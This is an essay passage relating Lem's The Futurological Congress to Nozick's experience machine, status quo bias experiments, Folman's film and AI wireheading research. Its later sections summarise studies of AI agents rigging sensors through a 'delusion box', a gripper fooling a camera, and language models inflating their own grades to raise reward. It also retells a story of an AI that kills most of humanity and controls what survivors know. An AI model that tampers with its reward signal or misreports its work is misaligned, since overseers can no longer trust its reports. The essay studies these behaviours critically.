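Tichy is much more like these students than like Nozick's reader. He never chose the illusion, and he learns of it only after living in it for some time. As in the prison version, the truth is far worse than the illusion, and Tichy sides with the three students who would take the prison. Status quo bias cannot easily explain his choice, because it would pull him back towards the pheasant and the gilded dining room. Unlike the students in the story, though, he had a life before psychem and remembers it.

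The reversed case may simply move the bias to the other side, since the machine is now what people are used to. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to balance the two. He first gave Nozick's original to 79 students, 84% of whom preferred reality. Others read about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and will not remember choosing. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 54.5% said the machine would be best for Boris, compared with 16% who would plug into Nozick's.

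### What status quo bias undermines

Nozick's followers had argued that most people refuse the machine, and that the best explanation is that reality is valuable in itself. Status quo bias offers another explanation for some of the refusals, so the refusals alone can no longer refute hedonism. By Weijers's own breakdown, though, it accounts for only part of the change. Of roughly 40 percentage points between Nozick's case and Boris's, removing the status quo contributed 12. Choosing for a stranger contributed another 12, and clearing away irrelevant details contributed 16. (One such detail was the break every two years, which some of those who refused thought would be depressing.)

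The bias also doesn't show that people are indifferent to reality. In De Brigard's version without details, about half the students left the only life they had known for one they had been told nothing about. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) returns to the inverted case and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there, but the students' answers fall well short of supporting his title. Rowland repeated the Boris story with 81 people, making both lives equally happy, and 73 chose the real one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the study is badly flawed because nobody could answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much, because Boris gave up no happiness by choosing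 it.

In 2011, Basil Smith denied that the students' reluctance to leave the machine was a bias. He argued that it is rational to want to keep the familiar people and places that leaving would take away. Weijers later tested a similar idea. Of 140 Americans asked about a machine of their own, 42% said they should accept it. Of another 101 people, who read that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines, 68% said they should accept.

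Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. A pill seems closer to Lem, but theirs changed how people felt and not how they perceived the world, so it corresponds to the novel's mood drugs. People's willingness to take it is weak evidence that they would accept mascons.

The prison result is the best evidence Symington could cite. Rowland infers from it that many people value reality but value pleasure more, and such people might well take Symington's drug if he offered it. But the students answered for themselves after hearing the truth. Symington cannot ask people without waking them up, and some would refuse. If three in 24 refused, he would be drugging more than eight billion of his 69 billion people against their will, though so small a sample cannot establish that rate. He could not appeal to their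 contentment afterwards either. If people cling to whatever life they are used to, they will tend to cling to an illusion forced on them, so their wish to stay does not show that he was entitled to put them there.

### Nozick on utopias

Hryniewicz compares Lem with the same book by Nozick, but he discusses its criticism of utopias and not the experience machine. Nozick imagines cavemen meeting to design the best society for all time and then starting to build it. He asks whether the things that make us smile at them don't also apply to us. Utopians want to remake a whole society on a detailed plan that nobody has tried. They think of the result as perfect, so they leave no room for change. A change for the better would show that the society had not been perfect, and so would a change for the worse, since a perfect society would not have allowed it.

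This bears on Symington more directly than the tank does. Symington claims only to have given a ruined society a bearable end. But he has made that society as rigid as a perfect one, since its members cannot choose another arrangement or even learn that they are living under this one. Hryniewicz observes that Lem wasn't satisfied with the familiar warning that people in a utopia may get bored and rebel, because technology can suppress the boredom too. Hryniewicz cites B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), in which the controllers boast that people under their control feel free and do what they want, so there is no revolt. In Lem's version, the controllers have not only taken away people's freedom but also disabled those who might have told them they were wrong about the ice.

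### Folman's film: people who choose the drug

The Israeli director Ari Folman based *The Congress* (2013) loosely on the novel, mixing live action with animation. Robin Wright plays a version of herself, an actress whose career is fading. She lets the studio Miramount scan her and own her image for twenty years. When the contract runs out, the studio wants to make a drug that would let anyone "be" Robin Wright, as The Paris Review puts it. She travels to a congress in an animated zone, which visitors enter by inhaling from an ampoule that a border guard hands them. Rebels attack, doctors freeze her, and she wakes twenty years later in what the film calls the era of free choice. People there take chemicals to become whoever they like, such as Michael Jackson or Frida Kahlo.

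Powierska (2015), in *Jeśli to halucynacja, to nader, nader realistyczna*, contrasts this with Lem's drugs, which those in power impose and nobody can avoid. She links the novel's drugs to communist propaganda, and notes that Folman dropped the political reading and criticized Hollywood and consumer society instead.

Consent removes the main complaint against Symington. Someone who knowingly inhales the ampoule has not been tricked, so the question becomes Nozick's question of whether this is a good way to live. Powierska doubts that the choice is really free. When Wright asks what will happen if she wants no part in the chemical party, her companion Dylan says she will find she can't refuse, because she would no longer belong to this world and would be on the other side, where the truth is.

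Nobody in the scene forces Wright to go over, but each person who does makes it lonelier to stay behind. Weijers's respondents reacted to the same pressure when they read that their families and friends had already gone. Wright also opposed the new era and slept through its arrival. She sets out to find her children, including a son who is losing his sight and hearing. Nozick had set such ties aside by supposing that everyone else could plug in too. Even if the people in Folman's film have a right to dream, that does not settle what they owe to anyone they leave outside.

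## Wireheading, the delusion box and the novel's place in writing about AI

The people in Folman's film drug themselves. In a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, which Lem described in the *Summa*, rats did something similar by pressing a pedal that sent current through a wire in their heads. The wire gave "wireheading" its name. The word now means getting reward by acting on the reward signal or its measurement instead of achieving what the reward normally tracks. A hungry rat usually has to find food to get the reward, but the current delivers it without the food.

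### What happened to the rats

In a popular version of the story, the rats pressed the pedal until they starved. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) repeats something like it in the introduction and corrects it later. Olds and Milner did not measure starvation, because they killed the animals to examine them. In 1964 Routtenberg did report rats that starved themselves, but he recorded only their weight loss, since he too needed them alive at the end. The deaths come mostly from experiments with drugs. When monkeys had unlimited access to cocaine or amphetamines, most died within five days.

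Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a human case from 1986. Surgeons had put electrodes into a woman's brain to treat chronic pain, and she found that one of them produced erotic sensations. She came to stimulate herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. She had no false beliefs about her situation, whereas Lem's citizens don't know what is happening to them and would presumably object if they did.

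Turchin and Denkenberger think wireheading alone is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, though it might contribute to a collapse by lowering birth rates and making people neglect themselves. They doubt that everyone would succumb, because most people avoid hard drugs even when they can get them, and natural selection would favour those who resist. Lem had the same doubt about phantomatic machines, but for different reasons.

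### The delusion box

An artificial agent can wirehead without an electrode. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will notice that it can alter its sensors to always report a win.

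In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau turned this worry into a formal argument, which Hibbard summarizes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). At each step an agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. Ring and Orseau add a delusion box, which the observation must pass through before it reaches the agent. The agent programs the box as part of its action, so it can make the box turn any observation into any other. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, and its reward arrives as part of the observation. It can therefore set the box to show the maximum reward whatever is happening outside.

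Hibbard says the delusion box "in a sense" formalizes what the rats did. The box also combines two things that Lem kept separate, because it can falsify both the scenery, as a phantomatic machine does, and the reward, as the electric current did for the rats.

To see whether the agent would use the box, let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box brings a reward of 1 at every step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so using it is worth at least P on average. Let r, which is less than 1, be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. If there is no box, the agent can get at most 1, so declining is worth at most rP + (1 − P).

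With r = 0.6 the two bounds work out as follows:

| P | Using the box: at least | Declining: at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| about 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

At P = 0.5 the bounds allow either choice to be better. They cross at P = 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.71 here, and above that point using the box is certain to be the better choice. An agent that does very well honestly needs a higher P before this holds. With r = 0.99, the crossing point is about 0.99. But it is always below 1, and an agent in a world with a box can push P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, so honest success only delays the switch to the box.

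Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent will use the box. One tries to reach a fixed goal as quickly as possible and can make the box show the goal reached. The other tries to predict its next observation correctly, which is easy if the box always shows the same thing. A knowledge-seeking agent, which seeks observations it thought improbable, will not use the box consistently, presumably because it learns little from pictures it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau write these arguments formally, but Hibbard notes that they are not complete proofs.

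### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Hibbard's remedy is to change what the agent's utility function scores. The agent first learns a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then scores the state of the world as the model represents it. Hibbard gives his dogs as an example. He can't see them as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them, and he judges their happiness from that belief. If he watches a film in the evening, he will see many things that aren't real, but he knows it is a film, so his beliefs about the dogs stay the same.

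An agent is rarely certain about the state of the world, so it weights the utility of each possible state by its probability. If its model gives a 90% chance that the dogs are content, and its utility function assigns 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't, the expected utility is 0.9. The agent could make the delusion box show two blissful dogs, but it has a record of its own actions, including programming the box. It can therefore attribute the picture to the box, and the expected utility stays at 0.9. For this reason Hibbard makes utility depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

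The drawback is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. He can only describe what the agent should look for, such as a person with a certain name and face, and hope that something in the finished model matches. If nothing does, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard grants that the method won't work in an environment about which the designer knows nothing, and he supports it with two worked examples instead of a general proof. He still recommends it in his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), where he also hopes that people will use superintelligent machines for scientific discovery and not "to pursue a hedonistic dead end".

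Everitt and Hutter agree that an agent of this general type has no reason to falsify its reward signal, because the signal is not part of the quantity it maximizes. They connect the difference to Nozick's experience machine, writing that a reinforcement-learning agent would plug in and a utility agent would not.

In an appendix, however, Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent can wirehead even if its utility function scores states of the world, because its sensors are part of the world. If a designer carelessly writes a function that scores whatever the sensors report in a given state, the best state is one with rigged sensors. The agent would then wirehead even though it understood its situation accurately. To prevent this, the function must ignore the condition of the sensors and score only the rest of the world, such as the position on a chessboard.

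Another problem arises when the agent has to learn what its goal is. In their example, a chess program assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and a one-third probability to losing being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Losing therefore has an expected value of −1/3, and the program should avoid it. But the program could choose evidence that favours an easier goal, by deliberately losing and setting its reward sensor to always read 1. If it then treats that reading as proof that losing was the goal all along, its new estimate of the loss's value is 1, the highest possible score.

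Everitt and Hutter would allow an action only if the rewards the agent expects after it match those predicted by its present beliefs about the goal. After a loss, those beliefs give a reward of 1 only a one-in-three chance, but a rigged sensor would make it certain, so the rule forbids rigging the sensor. They compare rigging it to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. In a simulation with twenty states, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with a sensor that inflated its reward, while the agent that followed the rule chose accurate sensors under most settings.

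### Tichy and Symington as agents

These computer scientists do not discuss Tichy, so any comparison with him is an interpretation. Still, he fits Hibbard's description rather well. When he says he would rather freeze on a rubbish heap and know it, he is judging the state of the world, not his sensations. But he must build his model of the world from senses that may be drugged.

Hibbard's agent can discount what the delusion box shows because it knows that it programmed the box. Tichy has no such knowledge, because he took in the drugs by breathing and drinking. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent's sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with them. They also say that removing the agent's incentive to wirehead does not stop somebody else from wireheading it, which is what has happened to nearly everyone in Lem's city.

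Careful reasoning would help Tichy only up to a point. Hibbard's agent adopts the model that best combines simplicity with agreement with its observations. At the restaurant table, this method favours believing the illusion, because a pheasant is a much simpler explanation than gruel, an undetectable drug and a government that sprays it. The illusion loses this advantage when the agent also has to explain why people in comfortable cars are out of breath. An agent with the right motive and a good method might therefore well come to suspect the mascons. But it could not tell from this how many layers of illusion remained, and Tichy's own excellent explanation of the panting turned out to be part of a dream.

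The agent in Ring and Orseau's argument chooses the delusion box, programs it and so satisfies its utility function. The parallel with the novel fails in an important respect, because Lem's citizens are deceived by their rulers and have no such choice. Customers who knowingly buy a Napoleon pill do resemble the agent, but they are a minor part of the novel.

The rulers make a better comparison. They say they cannot stop the glaciers, so they hide them, like a system that improves the reports instead of the facts. This too is an interpretation of the novel, not something Lem wrote. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) mentions a real robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object. Anyone relying on the camera was misled, as Symington's subjects are, though Symington himself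 knows the temperature.

Africa and Ting classify the gripper's behavior as reward hacking, their broader term for exploiting a flawed measure of success, and reserve "wireheading" for interference with the measuring itself. The gripper shows that this line is hard to draw, since blocking a camera's view looks a lot like interference. It differs from Symington in that it could have learned to grasp the object, while he insists that the real task is impossible.

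Other writers on AI have considered systems that act on people instead of on sensors. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a faulty AI, built to be friendly, might wirehead humans because it believes pleasure is what they really want. Hibbard's book discusses the related danger that an AI might corrupt the source of its rewards, which can mean changing the people it is supposed to satisfy. As a safeguard, he proposes judging an outcome at one time by the values people hold at another. In the novel, this could mean asking people before their first dose what they think of the drugged city, so that contentment produced by the drugs would not count in the drugs' favour.

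### Language models that grade themselves

Africa (UK AI Security Institute) and Ting (Ateneo de Manila University) tested whether language models will learn to falsify reports about their own work. Developers increasingly have models assess their own answers during training, which gives the models some influence over their reward.

They first prove a simple result. Suppose an agent can always take an action that yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some lower amount. Then taking that action is better than honest work by at least the difference between those two amounts, however much the agent cares about the future. This agrees with the last row of the table above, where the agent is certain that the box exists.

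For the experiment they took two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave them three tasks. The models had to say whether a film review was positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model answered and its reward was an external score for the answer.
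- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

The effect was largest in summarization. When Llama graded itself for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy in the control condition was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the selfgrade condition, it reached about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. They suggest that manipulation looks more attractive when it is less clear what a good answer is.

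Some of this inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Inflation on summaries was about 0.55 even in the honest condition, where flattering grades earned no reward, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation in the honest condition was near zero or negative. Models could also inflate their grades without abandoning the task, as Mistral did when it overrated itself on arithmetic but still got about 75% of it right.

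The result is real but not very surprising, because in the selfgrade condition a bad summary could earn as much as a good one. The training rewarded high grades, and the models learned to give them. The result doesn't show that either model worked out that it could seize control of its reward, as the chess program does in Everitt and Hutter's example. Africa and Ting stress that the experiment was small, and warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a direct reward, for instance to influence whether a company deploys it. The models were producing false reports, which is closer to what Symington does than to what happens to Tichy.

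### Who cites the novel

Resemblances to Lem's novel are easier to find than documented citations of it. Neither Everitt and Hutter, who cite Nozick, nor Africa and Ting cite Lem. Turchin and Denkenberger never mention him, although their article is about whole societies succumbing to artificial pleasure and draws freely on fiction. They discuss *The Final Circle of Paradise* by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, in which people build an irresistible hallucination device out of an ordinary radio. They also refer to a techno-opera by Argonov, a *Star Trek* episode and a film by Wim Wenders. Nozick's passage on the experience machine does not mention Lem either.

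These works are too few to show that nobody in the field has cited *The Futurological Congress*, but they contain no evidence that it shaped the theory of wireheading.

Writers who do connect Lem with AI often choose other books. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, draw warnings from five stories in *The Cyberiad*, Lem's comic fables about two robot inventors. In one story, a giant thinking machine insists that two and two make seven and chases its maker when he insults it. Their bibliography lists no other book by Lem. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) uses the *Summa* to discuss whether a perfect copy of a person would be the same person. A blog post, *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, matches machine swarms with *The Invincible* and language models with *The Cyberiad*'s electronic poet. The full title of avturchin's *AI safety in the age of neural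 networks* (2016) refers to a prediction Lem made in 1959, more than a decade before *The Futurological Congress*. avturchin is probably the same Turchin, so he probably knew something of Lem when he chose the Strugatskys.

The Polish journalist Wojciech Orliński (2026) makes the boldest claim of influence in *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata*, where he says that Lem long ago described how AI might kill everyone and that one can safely assume Lem inspired today's warnings. He argues this because Lem is popular in Silicon Valley and some leading AI researchers, such as Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki, are Polish. That makes influence possible but is weak evidence for it. His example is also a different book, *Golem XIV*, in which a superintelligent computer lectures to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in about 2026. Orliński says that Lem meant much of his fiction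 as a joke and that *Golem XIV* is among the minority of works in which he seriously tried to predict the future. This may help explain why writers on AI pass over *The Futurological Congress*, a farce about chemistry with human beings in charge.

One recent story resembles the novel's situation without any sign that the novel influenced it. In *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (2025), the Polish economist Jakub Growiec imagines a benevolent AI that painlessly kills 85% of humanity, calls this a humanitarian measure, and offers each survivor a personalized justification. Two years later, one survivor says that greenhouse gas emissions have certainly fallen, and another replies that they know only what the AI tells them about its actions. A reader who commented on the story was reminded of a different Lem novel, *Return from the Stars*, in which people have made themselves peaceful and incurious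 by altering everyone's psychology.
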